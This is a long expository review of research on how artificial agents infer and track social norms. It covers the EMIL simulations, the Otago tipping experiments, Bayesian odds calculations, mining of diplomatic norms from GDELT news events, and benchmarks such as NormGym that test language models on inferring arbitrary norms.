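| Features the agent perceives | Savarimuthu and colleagues | The fact that distance from a bin matters |
| Features the agent perceives | Ayub and Wagner | The correct category of each room |
| A hidden state the agent infers | Tan and colleagues | The concept of ownership, and some of the owners |

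An agent may merge two contexts into one if its vocabulary lacks the feature that decides whether a norm applies. Ayub and Wagner's robot was told that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second. It had only the label "library" for both, so it combined the answers into the interval [0, 0.5]. If the first was a silent reading room and the second a group-study area, more visits to both would give the robot a more precise estimate of how often libraries permit quiet talking, but that estimate would still be wrong for each room.

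An agent may also tie a norm to a feature that only happens to coincide with the real condition. In the ownership simulation, each person's blocks lay close together. Without the concept of ownership, the system could have learned "do not throw away blocks in this area", which would work until somebody moved a block. Tan and colleagues' system could not have corrected this rule by inferring who owned the blocks, because a prohibition changes the system's beliefs about ownership only if one of its rules mentions ownership.

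The agent may also mistake compliance for a violation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a learner that watches a classroom without distinguishing roles. It sees one person behaving differently from nearly everyone else and infers that this person, the teacher, is breaking the norms.

Disagreement that persists as evidence accumulates may, but need not, mean that the context is too broad. The 42% of people who thought that talking was permitted in the library may have disagreed with the rest about the norm, or they may have been thinking of the checkout desk. An agent that had recorded which part of the library each answer was about could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the answers vary by part. Of the systems in the table, only Ayub and Wagner's robot can add a new context while it is running, and a person would have to tell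 it that "silent library" is a separate category.

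## Agents that move between groups, and norms that change

An agent that ties a norm to the right context can still end up with an outdated belief if it moves to another group or its own group changes the rule. In their 2007 plan for the EMIL project, Andrighetto and colleagues observe that legal and social norms tend to decay quickly and be replaced by new ones, except for a few very old norms such as keeping one's word. They list when and why a norm loses its force as an open question.

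### Four settings and one shared action

The EMIL researchers studied movement by comparing norm recognisers, which use EMIL-A's recognition module, with imitators, which copy the majority. Andrighetto and Cecconi (2013), in *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*, made this comparison in what they call a highly fragmented social environment. Bradford rebuilt their model in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)* and describes the original design, which has four settings with three possible actions each. Two of the actions are unique to each setting and the third is available in all of them, making nine in total. In Bradford's version, each agent visits the settings in its own random order and stays for a varying time in each.

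Suppose customers in a café can wave to the waiter, sit and wait, or queue, and customers in a pharmacy can take a ticket, ask at the counter, or queue. Queueing is the only action the two settings share.

*The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2010) reports that imitators moving between settings could not converge stably on a single action, but recognisers could.

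The imitators fail because they copy only the majority in their current setting. An imitator in the café waves if most people there are waving. When it goes to the pharmacy, where it can't wave, it copies the majority there, and what it did in the café has no effect. Nothing therefore leads the four settings to the same action. If each settled at random on one of its three actions, all four would settle on queueing only once in 81 times. Agents also keep arriving and leaving, so a narrow majority in one setting may not last.

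A recogniser keeps its norms when it moves between settings. Suppose that in each setting it has a 30% chance of accepting any given action there as a norm, and that it never drops a norm. If agents wave to the waiter in only one of four settings but queue in all four, then after visiting all four the recogniser has a 30% chance of holding the waving norm and a 76% chance of holding the queueing norm. Agents that hold the queueing norm then queue wherever they go and tell others to do the same, which makes others more likely to accept the norm.

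### Recognition or just memory?

The comparison changes two things at once, because the recognisers have both a memory and a concept of norms, and the imitators have neither. A fairer comparison would use an imitator that remembered what it had seen in earlier settings. Suppose it sees 30 actions in each setting, evenly divided among the three available. It sees 10 people queue in the café. After the pharmacy, it has seen 20 people queue, 10 take a ticket and 10 ask at the counter. It would therefore queue, because that is the action it has seen most often, without any concept of a norm.

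Bradford's version gives another reason to suspect that memory explains much of the recognisers' advantage. His agents send messages about whatever they are doing, at a random strength, and a strong message stands for a "must". The messages therefore carry no information about what the sender expects of others, yet Bradford still reports that the recognisers were better at converging. They clear their counts of observed behaviour when they change settings, so they carry over mainly their list of accepted norms.

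Bradford objects that the EMIL researchers in effect define a norm as any action common to several settings. He points out that people stand in line to do something else, such as buy medicine, whereas agents in the model queue instead of doing what the setting is for. If they all did so everywhere, there would no longer be several settings. He also asks whether the result would hold with many shared actions or with none. With none, agents could not converge on a single action, because no action would be available in all four settings.

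### When a barrier stops movement

In their 2009 simulations, Andrighetto and colleagues suddenly prevented agents from moving between settings. Recognisers could then form new norms that did not depend on which actions were most frequent. The researchers conclude that such an external constraint makes it easier for new norms to arise.

Separation probably helps local norms because agents stay where the norms apply. Before the barrier, an agent that believed "take a ticket" soon left for places without tickets. Afterwards it stays in the pharmacy, where the same agents hear its message repeatedly and can confirm the norm by watching one another.

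A minority action can become a norm because recognisers only need compliance to pass a threshold, which may be well below half. Bradford's version draws each agent's threshold at random between 0 and 70%. If 20% of the people in the pharmacy take tickets, compliance passes the threshold of about 29% of the agents, who recognise the norm if they also receive enough messages about it. Once those agents take tickets themselves, compliance rises and passes other agents' thresholds.

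Andrighetto and colleagues use the result to argue that norms differ from conventions, because a belief about what one must do can spread separately from the most common behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that agents can identify norms, because the pharmacy had no ticket norm for them to find. They were creating one, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's three learners did when they settled on rules that none of them had held. A harder test would come after the barrier was lifted, when agents with firm and different local norms met.

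### Is carrying a norm across settings a success?

Carrying a norm from one setting to another is a success only if the norm holds in both. Suppose queueing is the norm in three of the four settings, but people in the pharmacy expect one another to take a ticket. Recognisers that queue everywhere have converged perfectly but are wrong in the pharmacy. Imitators that copy the locals are right in all four settings if most locals comply, yet they fail on a measure of convergence.

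The EMIL design cannot separate these cases because it has no independent fact about which norm holds where. It also rules out a common mistake, carrying a local norm into a place where it doesn't hold, as a traveller does by tipping in New Zealand. An EMIL agent can't wave to the waiter in the pharmacy because that action doesn't exist there. An agent can make the opposite mistake, using the shared action where a local one is expected, but this counts towards convergence.

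A better test would make every action available in every setting, fix some norms that hold everywhere and others that hold in only one setting, and count both kinds of error. The recognisers' success in the current simulations shows that agents with a memory for norms can coordinate across settings, but not that they notice when the norms differ.

### A restaurant where the waiters fall silent

The Otago group tested a case where agents stay in the same group but the evidence for a norm disappears. In its restaurant simulation, the waiters stopped punishing non-tippers at iteration 300 and started again at iteration 600. Each agent that had identified the tipping norm looked for it again after 50 iterations and deleted the norm if the search failed.

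| Iteration | What happened |
|---|---|
| 300 | Waiters stop punishing |
| 400 | Agents begin to drop the norm |
| 500 | All agents have dropped it |
| 600 | Waiters start punishing again |
| 700 | Some agents have identified the norm again |
| 850 | All agents have identified it again |

If agents switched at an even rate between these points, the average agent dropped the norm about 150 iterations late and regained it about 175 iterations late. If the waiters had fallen silent for only 100 iterations, hardly any agent would have detected the change.

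The lag is longer than the settings would suggest. In these experiments agents remembered at most 50 iterations, so the last sanctions should have left their memory by iteration 350. A check every 50 iterations should then have removed the norm from every agent by about iteration 400, but the first agents only dropped it around then. The researchers don't explain the extra delay. One possible reason is that their design lets an agent whose norms have been stable suspend its search for a while.

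They present the experiment as showing that agents can add, remove and modify norms, but it shows only agents removing a norm and then adding the same one back. It doesn't include a modified norm, such as a service charge replacing the tip, where the agent would have to drop one rule while learning another that explains some of the same behaviour.

The norm may also never have gone away. The researchers say punishers might stop because they have moved to another society or because punishing has become too burdensome. In the second case, they may still expect others to follow the norm, as a waiter who is tired of shouting may still expect a tip. The norm would then have been in force throughout, and the agents that had dropped it by iteration 500 would have been wrong.

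The experiment did not include the harder case, in which sanctions stop because everyone complies. The agents' inferred norms did not affect how they behaved, so some restaurant customers still never tipped, and nobody sanctioned them anymore. This was good evidence that something had changed, but the mining algorithm could not use it without sanctioned episodes to start from.

### How long should an agent remember?

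An agent that deletes a norm when it can't find any recent sanctions has to choose how far back to look. With a short memory it gives up norms that people still obey, and with a long one it goes on obeying norms that no longer exist.

The table shows the chance, at a single check, that an agent finds no sanction in its memory and so drops a norm that is still in force. The visits are independent, and the two sanctioning rates are invented.

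| Visits remembered | One visit in 20 ends in a sanction | One visit in 100 ends in a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

To keep this chance below 1%, the agent must remember 90 visits at the higher rate and 459 at the lower one. But if the norm ends, the last sanction stays in memory for 90 or 459 more visits. The better people obey a norm, the longer the agent needs to remember, and the longer it takes to notice that the norm has ended.

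An agent that shortens its memory can lose track of a norm that has not changed. In one of the Otago group's runs, an agent that could adjust its memory found the tipping norm at iteration 75 with a history length of 40. It then tried a length of 35 to save computation and failed to find the norm. It later raised the length to 50, but did not find the norm again until iteration 250. The researchers suggest that adjusting the history length will help when norms do change.

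Part of the difficulty comes from treating all silence alike, which an observer that calculates odds can avoid. With the earlier rates of shouting at non-tippers (60% with a norm, 5% without), each unpunished non-tipper multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by 0.42. A customer who tips leaves the odds almost unchanged if the observer considers only the waiter's reaction.

Odds bring a different problem. If the observer assumes that norms never change, the odds accumulate without limit, so the longer it has lived in a society, the more slowly it notices a change. Suppose it starts from even odds and sees 20 non-tippers, and waiters shout at 12 of them. If the norm then ends, it takes 27 unpunished non-tippers in a row to bring the odds back below even. If the observer had instead seen 100 non-tippers, 60 of them punished, it would take 133.

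A standard remedy is to build the possibility of change into the model. Let h be the chance that the norm appears or disappears between one customer and the next, and p the probability that it is in force. Before each new observation, the observer calculates

new p = (1 − h) × p + h × (1 − p).

If h is 1%, p can't exceed 99% before the next observation, however long the agent has watched. Seeing five non-tippers in a row go unpunished is then always enough for the agent to conclude that the norm is probably not in force.

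This observer also loses confidence in norms that nobody breaks. If it uses only the waiters' reactions and sees 100 tippers in a row, p drifts down from 99% to about 56%. To prevent this, it must also count the tips as evidence. If 95% of customers tip when there is a norm and 50% when there isn't, each tip multiplies the odds by 1.9, and p settles at about 98% for as long as everybody tips. Using compliance as well as sanctions therefore reduces the trade-off considerably, though the observer has to know roughly how many people would tip anyway. It must also guess h, because a newcomer doesn't know how often the norms change.

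### Norms that could only grow stronger

The early EMIL-A had the opposite fault to the restaurant agents, because its norms could not fade. A norm's salience depended on how many instances of the normative belief the agent had stored, and it could only rise. The designers recognised that some norms became so salient that they interfered too much with the agent's decisions.

The fault matters most to an agent that moves. Suppose it has stored 40 instances of "you must tip" in one society and then settles in another, where people say "you must not tip". If salience is simply the number of instances, the new norm becomes more salient only after the agent has stored 41 instances of it. If the agent then goes home, the old norm becomes more salient again after only two more instances of "you must tip". After a few such moves, the agent follows the norm of the society where it has spent the most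 time, even if it now lives in the other one.

Rising salience may also have helped the recognisers converge in the simulations with several settings, because an agent that never loses a norm can hardly be unstable. But this inability to lose norms is a fault that would hamper an agent when norms really change.

The designers planned to let salience decline when a belief had been inactive for some time. This would let old norms fade, but it would also weaken norms that seldom apply, such as leaving when the alarm sounds. EMIL-I-A's rule, which lowers salience after unpunished violations, suits this purpose better.

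### Recognising a society the agent already knows

The restaurant agents relearned the tipping norm after the waiters resumed punishing, but some needed 250 iterations. They had deleted the norm and kept no record of it. An agent with such a record could have treated the first new shout as a sign that the norm was back.

Suppose an agent has lived in society A, where 80% of customers tip, and in society B, where 10% do. It is now in a restaurant but doesn't know which of the two societies it is in. The rates are illustrative, and we assume that each customer decides independently whether to tip.

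| Observation | Chance in A | Chance in B | Effect on the odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tips | 0.8 | 0.1 | × 8 |
| Customer does not tip | 0.2 | 0.9 | × 0.22 |

If an agent starts from even odds, seeing two customers who tip and one who doesn't gives odds of 8 × 8 × 0.22, or about 14 to 1, in favour of A. Three customers are therefore enough for the agent to recognise A, and it can then recall A's other norms from memory. An agent that had to estimate the tipping rate from scratch would need to see about 60 customers to get within 10 percentage points of the true 80% (with 95% confidence), and would still know nothing about the society's other norms.

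An agent can also recognize which society it is in without separating norms from habits. If people in A usually leave by the front door and people in B through the garden, the exit they use is useful evidence of where the agent is, even though nobody in either society minds which one people choose. The same is true of accents and uniforms.

The agent can go wrong if it is in a society it has never visited. Suppose five customers in ten tip. The odds are still about 18 to 1 in favour of A, since 8⁵ × 0.22⁵ is roughly 18, but five in ten is a poor fit to both societies. This sequence of observations would be 9 times as likely in a society where half the customers tip as in A. An agent that considers only A and B becomes confident that it is in A and applies all of A's norms in a society that may share few of them.

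An agent can protect itself by including "a society I don't know" among the hypotheses. It can't predict how many people tip there, so it might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Starting from equal probabilities for A, B and the unknown society, it then reaches these conclusions:

| Tips seen | A | B | Unknown society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 58% | 4% | 38% |
| 5 of 10 | 22% | 1% | 77% |
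| 8 of 10 | 77% | under 1% | 23% |

If two of three customers tip, the agent still leans towards A, but its confidence is far lower than the odds of 14 to 1. If five of ten tip, it should stop relying on stored norms and start learning. If eight of ten tip, A is the best explanation, although a new society with a similar tipping rate would look the same. Observing a second custom that differs between the societies would help more than watching whether more customers tip.

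None of the experiments with moving EMIL agents or silent waiters measured this ability. Their agents had no stored list of societies, so they could only carry a norm with them, keep it, or relearn it.

### Who draws the boundaries?

An agent has to know which observations come from the same society before it can choose among societies. If it moves from society A to society B without noticing and pools the customers it saw in both, it may conclude that about half of all customers tip. The main studies avoid this problem in different ways.

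| Study | Groups | Where the boundary comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EMIL simulations with movement | Four settings | Each agent is in one setting at a time and observes only the agents there |
| Otago parks | Two parks | Agents know when they have crossed the border |
| Otago restaurant | One, with a change over time | There is no boundary in space |
| Cranefield and colleagues (2016) | One | All observations come from one society |
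| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | One | The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms |
| Sarathy and colleagues | Two rooms | The researchers supply the rooms' names and how sure the agent is |

All six either take the boundary as given or don't use one. The EMIL settings would be easy to tell apart anyway, because each has two actions that exist in no other setting. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* comes closest to testing whether agents can infer the boundary, since its participants had to judge how widely a rule applied, but they were human adults and the experiment presented the groups to them.

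An agent that already knows both societies could in principle detect the border from their norms. Suppose it has been in A and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has just crossed into B. Each customer who leaves without tipping multiplies the odds of B by 4.5. After three in a row, the two societies are about equally likely, and after four the odds are about 4 to 1 that the agent has crossed. If it doesn't know B, the same four customers might mean that it has crossed a border, that the norm in A has changed, or that four people from A were stingy. Seeing whether the waiters still mind would help to rule out the last explanation. Going back to where it last saw people tip would help to distinguish the other two.

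### Belonging to several groups at once

People usually belong to several groups, and members of different groups may be in the same place. Suppose that 30% of a restaurant's customers work for a firm that forbids its staff to tip, and they never do. The other 70% follow the local norm and tip on 90% of visits. An observer that can't tell the two groups apart sees a tip on 63% of visits. An EMIL-A agent with a threshold of 70% would conclude that the restaurant has no tipping norm, although both groups have a clear rule.

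If the observer sees each customer only once, it cannot discover the two groups from the tips, because a single group in which everybody tips 63% of the time would look the same. The observer can tell these cases apart when customers come back.

| Over two visits, the customer tips | One group, 63% tipping | Two groups, 90% and 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Both times | 40% | 57% |
| Once | 47% | 13% |
| Neither time | 14% | 31% |

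If there are two groups, far fewer customers tip on one visit and not on the other. Records of individuals can therefore reveal groups that totals conceal, though they can't show that the groups have different norms, since a mix of generous and stingy customers would produce the same pattern. To tell whether the norms differ, the observer would need to see how each group reacts to its members' behavior, for instance whether the firm rebukes an employee who tips.

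Overlap between groups also exposes their members to conflicting norms. The firm's employees are customers too, so the waiter expects them to leave a tip that the firm forbids. Andrighetto and colleagues expected agents to handle such conflicts by giving one norm priority. Bradford's recogniser can hold several norms for the same setting, and it follows the one with the greatest accumulated message strength. Under this rule, an employee who had recently heard more from waiters than from the firm would tip. The Otago group left identifying conflicting norms for future work, and noted that other researchers were studying how to resolve such conflicts.

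An agent has to identify a conflict between norms before resolving it. If the waiter shouts at an employee who hasn't tipped, an observer that knows of only one group records an ordinary violation. If it learned that the customer works for the firm, it could see that he was obeying his employer's rule against tipping and had put it above the waiter's norm. It would learn from a few such cases how the firm's staff rank the two norms, which it would need to know before joining the firm.

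## Tests on records of human behaviour and the use of language models

The earlier experiments used simulated restaurants, parks and road maps, and their designers decided what counted as an event and which events were sanctions. Records of real behaviour seldom have such labels. An observer with only newspaper stories about restaurants would first have to work out which stories described the same visit, and whether a waiter who "turned cool" was punishing somebody.

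### A year of news about governments

Murali and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for norms among governments. They used GDELT, a free database with over half a billion records of events, which its software codes from news reports. Each event has a date, two actors and a code from a scheme called CAMEO, which has 20 broad types such as "consult", "provide aid", "disapprove", "threaten" and "fight". For example, a report that Albania had denounced Yugoslavia's suppression of ethnic Albanian unrest is coded as "disapprove".

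The researchers took the events from June 2018 to June 2019 and kept only those between two national governments. They grouped events by linking any two that the same news source mentioned. Links could chain together, so if one report mentioned events A and B and another mentioned B and C, all three formed one group. Within each group, they sorted the events between each pair of countries by date.

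At first, some of the resulting sequences contained as many as 20,000 events. Many BBC reports shared identifiers, which made unrelated events look as if they came from the same report. Some well-known events also appeared as background in many stories, which linked those stories together. The researchers removed events with BBC identifiers and replaced every event that had more than 250 mentions with a separate copy for each mention. This left 513,906 sequences, the longest with 161 events.

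### Scoring 1,640 candidate norms

The 2016 Bayesian method compared a traveller's route with the other routes available. Nobody has a list of the plans available to a government, so Murali and colleagues used a statistical model called a sequence memoizer as their baseline. It learns to predict the next event from all the events before it. The model does not use the identities of the two countries involved, but it does distinguish which of them acted.

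Some candidate norms are unconditional, such as "governments must consult each other". Others have a trigger, such as "if one government consults another, the other must consult it in return". With 20 types of event, there are 20 unconditional obligations and 20 unconditional prohibitions. There are also 800 conditional obligations and 800 conditional prohibitions, since any of 20 triggers can combine with any of 20 actions, and the norm can bind either country. That makes 1,640 candidates.

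Once an event triggers a conditional norm, the probability of the rest of the sequence is the sum of three cases:

c × p(events | norm kept) + (1 − c) × s × p(events | norm broken, sanction) + (1 − c) × (1 − s) × p(events | norm broken, no sanction)

Here c is the compliance rate and s is the share of violations that draw a sanction. Dividing the result by the baseline's probability for the same events gives the factor by which the sequence changes the norm's odds. The 2016 observer needed the compliance rate as an input, but Murali and colleagues estimated both c and s from the data, separately for each norm.

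The database does not mark sanctions, so the researchers treated three of the 20 types as sanctions: "disapprove", "reject" and "reduce relations". They left out threats, assaults and fighting because they thought these were more likely to be subject to norms than reactions to a violation.

### The norms they found

The data favoured 173 of the 1,640 candidates over the hypothesis that there are no norms. Of these, 154 were conditional obligations, 16 were conditional prohibitions and three were unconditional obligations. These are the six with the highest odds:

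| Norm | Log odds | Compliance | Violations sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments must consult each other | 75,355 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| A government that another consults must consult it in return | 65,428 | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Governments must express an intent to cooperate | 21,551 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| A government must return an expression of intent to cooperate | 14,569 | 28.8% | 2.5% |
| A government must return diplomatic cooperation | 13,814 | 18.9% | 3.2% |
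| A government that consults another must also express an intent to cooperate with it | 12,092 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

(The paper's count of unsanctioned violations for the first norm, 349,043, doesn't fit its other counts. The number 394,043 would fit, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Governments break the last of these norms 98% of the time and hardly anyone objects, so it would be strange to call it something that governments expect of one another. It scores well because the odds measure how much a candidate norm improves the prediction of events, and even a rare pattern can improve prediction if it is distinctive enough.

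Some of the norms in the list also overlap, so the list contains less information than its length suggests. The first two norms have exactly the same number of fulfilments, 115,633, evidently because both count the sequences in which each government consulted the other. The third and fourth norms share their fulfilments in the same way.

### What the better fit shows

Murali and colleagues tested whether norms and probabilities together explain the data better than probabilities alone. Adding the top norm to the baseline raised the log likelihood of the data by 75,355. If the logarithms are natural, this makes each sequence about 16% more probable on geometric average. To check that the gain was not due to chance, they generated 58 artificial datasets of the same size from the baseline. Adding the norm made the fit worse in all 58, so the probability of such a gain under the baseline is below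 about 1.7%.

This is good evidence that the baseline misses something in the data, but that something need not be a norm. To calculate the probabilities for an obligation, the researchers trained additional memoizers only on sequences that include the obligatory event. News about summits probably follows a different course from news about wars, so a model that treats the two separately may predict both better, whether or not a norm exists. The researchers did not include a model that divided the sequences this way without assuming a norm. They also fitted and compared the models on the same year of data, so some of the gain may come from the extra flexibility. Testing the models on a second year of news would have been stricter.

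The researchers think the patterns are norms mainly because every one had some sanctions. But the method counts a rebuke as a sanction for failing to consult even if the rebuke was about fishing rights. It can even count a rebuke made before the failure is complete, because the obligations have no deadline and the program checks the sequence to its end for any consultation by the government. The researchers would need to know whether rebukes are rarer when governments do consult. Prohibition mining in the littering park lacked the same comparison, and as a result it flagged eating as possibly prohibited.

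Consultation may also be mutual by nature, since a meeting involves two governments. If the database records each meeting once per government, the second record would count as compliance with the duty to consult in return.

Murali and colleagues describe their work as a first step and say that social scientists need to validate the norms. There was no agreed list of diplomatic norms to compare them with, so there are no figures for precision or recall.

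### Rules that people have written down

Other researchers made the task easier by using records in which people state the norms. Murali and colleagues mention work by Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) on open-source software repositories and by Gao and Singh (2014) on business contracts. Their programs look for features of sentences, such as the words "must" and "must not". Gao and Singh's data contained 868 sentences.

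A search for these words alone would, like EMIL-A, miss norms that nobody states, and it lacks EMIL-A's check that people comply.

In the GDELT study, no single document contains the norm. The trigger, the violation and the sanction may be in different articles, and months may pass between them.

### What people did before the algorithm ran

The GDELT algorithm needed no hand-written norms, but people had made several decisions that determined which norms it could find.

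CAMEO divides its 20 event types into finer ones, but the researchers used only the 20, so they could not detect any norm that allows one kind of disapproval and forbids another.

The choice of sanctions changes how the algorithm classifies the same record. Suppose one government breaks a promise and the other responds with a threat. Because threats are not on the list of sanctions, the algorithm treats the broken promise as an unpunished violation. If the list had included "threaten", the algorithm would have counted the same exchange as evidence of enforcement.

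The researchers also chose to treat all governments as a single society. If the members of one alliance always consulted each other and other governments never did, the method would infer that all governments had a duty to consult, with a moderate rate of compliance. Murali and colleagues suggest that future work look for norms within particular groups of countries. The algorithm would then have to be given the groups or identify them itself.

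### Giving a language model the norms

Large language models seem well suited to this preparatory work, since they can read news stories and rules in ordinary language. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed ways to build agents that use these models to reason about norms in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*. A companion study by He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024), *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, tested one part of such reasoning, detecting norm violations.

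The researchers generated 80 short stories about a family of four, each with six to 30 events, such as "Emily entered the sunroom". The models received each story with a list of ten norms, such as "Kids should not enter crawl spaces", and had to identify the ones somebody had broken. Three people also judged each story, and their majority judgement served as the correct answer. ChatGPT-4 matched it 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%.

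The accuracy figures make the models look better at detecting violations than they are, because most of the norms were not broken in most of the stories. ChatGPT-4 found 49% of the violations and correctly classified 96% of the other cases. Its overall accuracy was 86%, which implies that about a fifth of the cases were violations (0.49v + 0.96(1 − v) ≈ 0.86 when v, the share of violations, is about 0.2). Llama 2's results imply the same share. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 80%, about the same as Mixtral and only about six points below ChatGPT-4.

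The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The more lasting limitation is that the task is the reverse of norm identification. The model is given the norm and looks for violations, whereas a newcomer has to infer the norm from how others react to violations.

The models also needed a detailed prompt. After several rounds of experiments, He and colleagues wrote one that explained who the parents and children were, where everybody was at the start, that nobody else was in the house, and that anything the story did not mention had not happened.

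### Remembering a norm and inferring one

Tests that use familiar norms can't distinguish a language model's ability to infer an unfamiliar norm from its ability to recall a common one. If a model leaves a tip after observing two customers do so, it may have learned the norm from those customers or from the many mentions of tipping in its training data.

ChatGPT-4's accuracy was lowest, at 62.5%, on the household norm that required all fruit and vegetables except bananas to be kept in the refrigerator. He and colleagues suspect that this was because the rule conflicted with what the models had learned about where people keep vegetables.

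Most tests measure recall or the application of a stated rule. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues compare their benchmark with 15 others. Nine are about social behaviour, and all of these use familiar conventions. Three use arbitrary rules, but they are puzzles that do not involve a society. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) adds pictures to the text to represent what a robot would see, but the paper still places this work with research on explicit norms.

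### Norms that no model has read about

NormGym tests the second ability by giving each simulated café or shop an arbitrary norm. The norms belong to four families. Access norms limit where agents may go, and procedure norms govern how or when they may move. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use a seat, a door or an area. This is how often each model completed its tasks without a violation, in the place where it had learned the norm:

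| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 49% | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 46% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 0% | 38% | 15% | 24% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

The difficulty of the task itself was rarely why the models failed. Claude Opus 5 reached 96% of its goals but often broke the norm on the way. The four smaller models succeeded at most 3% of the time. Agents trained by reinforcement learning reached 13% at best, although they had a million steps to learn each norm, compared with 200 for the language models.

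The human score is a poor estimate of how a typical person would do, because about four people tried each norm (50 people tried two each from a set of 25). If every person had a 41% chance of success on every norm, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. Li and colleagues included people mainly to check that the tasks were solvable, and the result does show that they were.

The models formed most of their correct beliefs in the first 50 steps and improved little afterwards, though they kept breaking norms and seeing sanctions. Fine-tuning a small model on 33 of the norms helped only slightly. On the other 17, its success rate rose from zero to 14% (seven of 51 episodes), but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

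*Reading the Room* tests the same ability in conversation. A newcomer joins a debate about difficult exam questions, where the established agents share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden norm. The 48 norms include writing fewer than 30 words, adding a particular symbol, and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". An agent that breaks the norm gets the reply "No response".

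Newcomers that only had a record of past debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet. They did better with an additional module that revised each message before they sent it. The most successful module on average, with 61% compliance, rewrote the newcomer's message to resemble those of the established agents, without trying to state the norm. A module that first wrote down the norm and then applied it achieved 63% compliance with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

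Success also depended on details unrelated to inferring a norm. With the rewriting module, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the required word.

### Copying instead of inferring

The rewriting module could do well because all the established agents followed the norm, so a newcomer could follow it by copying everything they did. To test whether the newcomers could tell the norm from other behaviour, the researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular word. The newcomers copied these habits too, and the better a model followed the norm, the more of them it tended to copy. In one case the norm required a certain symbol, and the model's description of the norm added a second symbol and two words that were only habits.

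A cautious newcomer might copy a harmless habit on purpose, since doing so has almost no downside. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that could identify the norm should have skipped the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all the models, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B.

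NormGym has a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm. The model still had a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, these were the easiest norms for the model, and NormGym marks every violation with a red cross as soon as it happens. The debate newcomers had weaker models and a less informative sanction, so it is unclear whether stronger models have overcome the problem or NormGym makes it easier.

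Researchers can also make the reverse mistake by concluding that language-model agents share a norm just because they behave alike. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises studies of language-model societies for treating convergence as evidence of a norm without measuring what the agents expect of one another. The same objection applies to the 173 norms in the GDELT study.

### How much of the preparation remains

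In these tests, language models took over only one of the jobs that people did for the GDELT study.

| | GDELT study | He and colleagues | NormGym | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Coded news, linked by the researchers' rules | Simple sentences | A list of positions and actions at each step | Written messages |
| Sanctions | Three event types chosen by the researchers | None | A signal for each violation | A fixed refusal |
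| Community | All governments | One family, with roles explained | One group of agents | One debate group |
| Candidate norms | 1,640, built from templates | Ten, all given | The model writes its own | Some modules write their own |

The models in the last two columns could describe a norm in their own words. This was an advance on the older algorithms, which could find only norms that their language could express. But the designers still labelled the sanctions and decided who belonged to the community.

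A language model could probably recognise many sanctions in ordinary text, such as a sarcastic reply on a mailing list, but none of these tests required a model to do so, or to notice that it had entered a different community. NormGym moves the newcomer to an unfamiliar place, where Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 55% to 51%. However, the same norm always applies there, so the agent succeeds by continuing to follow it, as in the EMIL simulations.

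### What a test of inference has to exclude

Inventing the norms prevents a model from recalling them, but only until the test becomes public. NormGym's paper lists all 50 norms, and a future model may be trained on it. To remain useful after publication, a test would have to generate new norms each time it is run.

A model can also comply with a norm by accident. Li and colleagues dealt with this by choosing test tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a planner that didn't know the norm scored zero. It is harder to rule out that a model is only copying the behaviour it observes. To do that, a test must include habits that nobody enforces, preferably ones that put a model at a disadvantage if it adopts them.

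NormGym should also include communities without any norm. Every community in it now has exactly one, so a model that always assumes a norm exists is always right. In real life, the same assumption would lead a newcomer to infer norms that don't exist.

In 2013, Andrighetto and colleagues called for reusable simulations into which researchers could plug different agents, and NormGym comes close to this. Records of human behaviour would be more realistic than a simulation, but the norms in them are mostly ones people have already written about. A language model given the GDELT data might therefore report that governments should consult each other based on its training text, without using any of the recorded events.

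Researchers could allow for this by asking the model for its guesses before showing it the records. If it names six of a restaurant's ten norms beforehand and seven afterwards, observation has added only one. They could also use records that a small community, such as a software project, produced after the model's training ended. A member of the project would then have to say which norms are in force, information that the GDELT study lacked.
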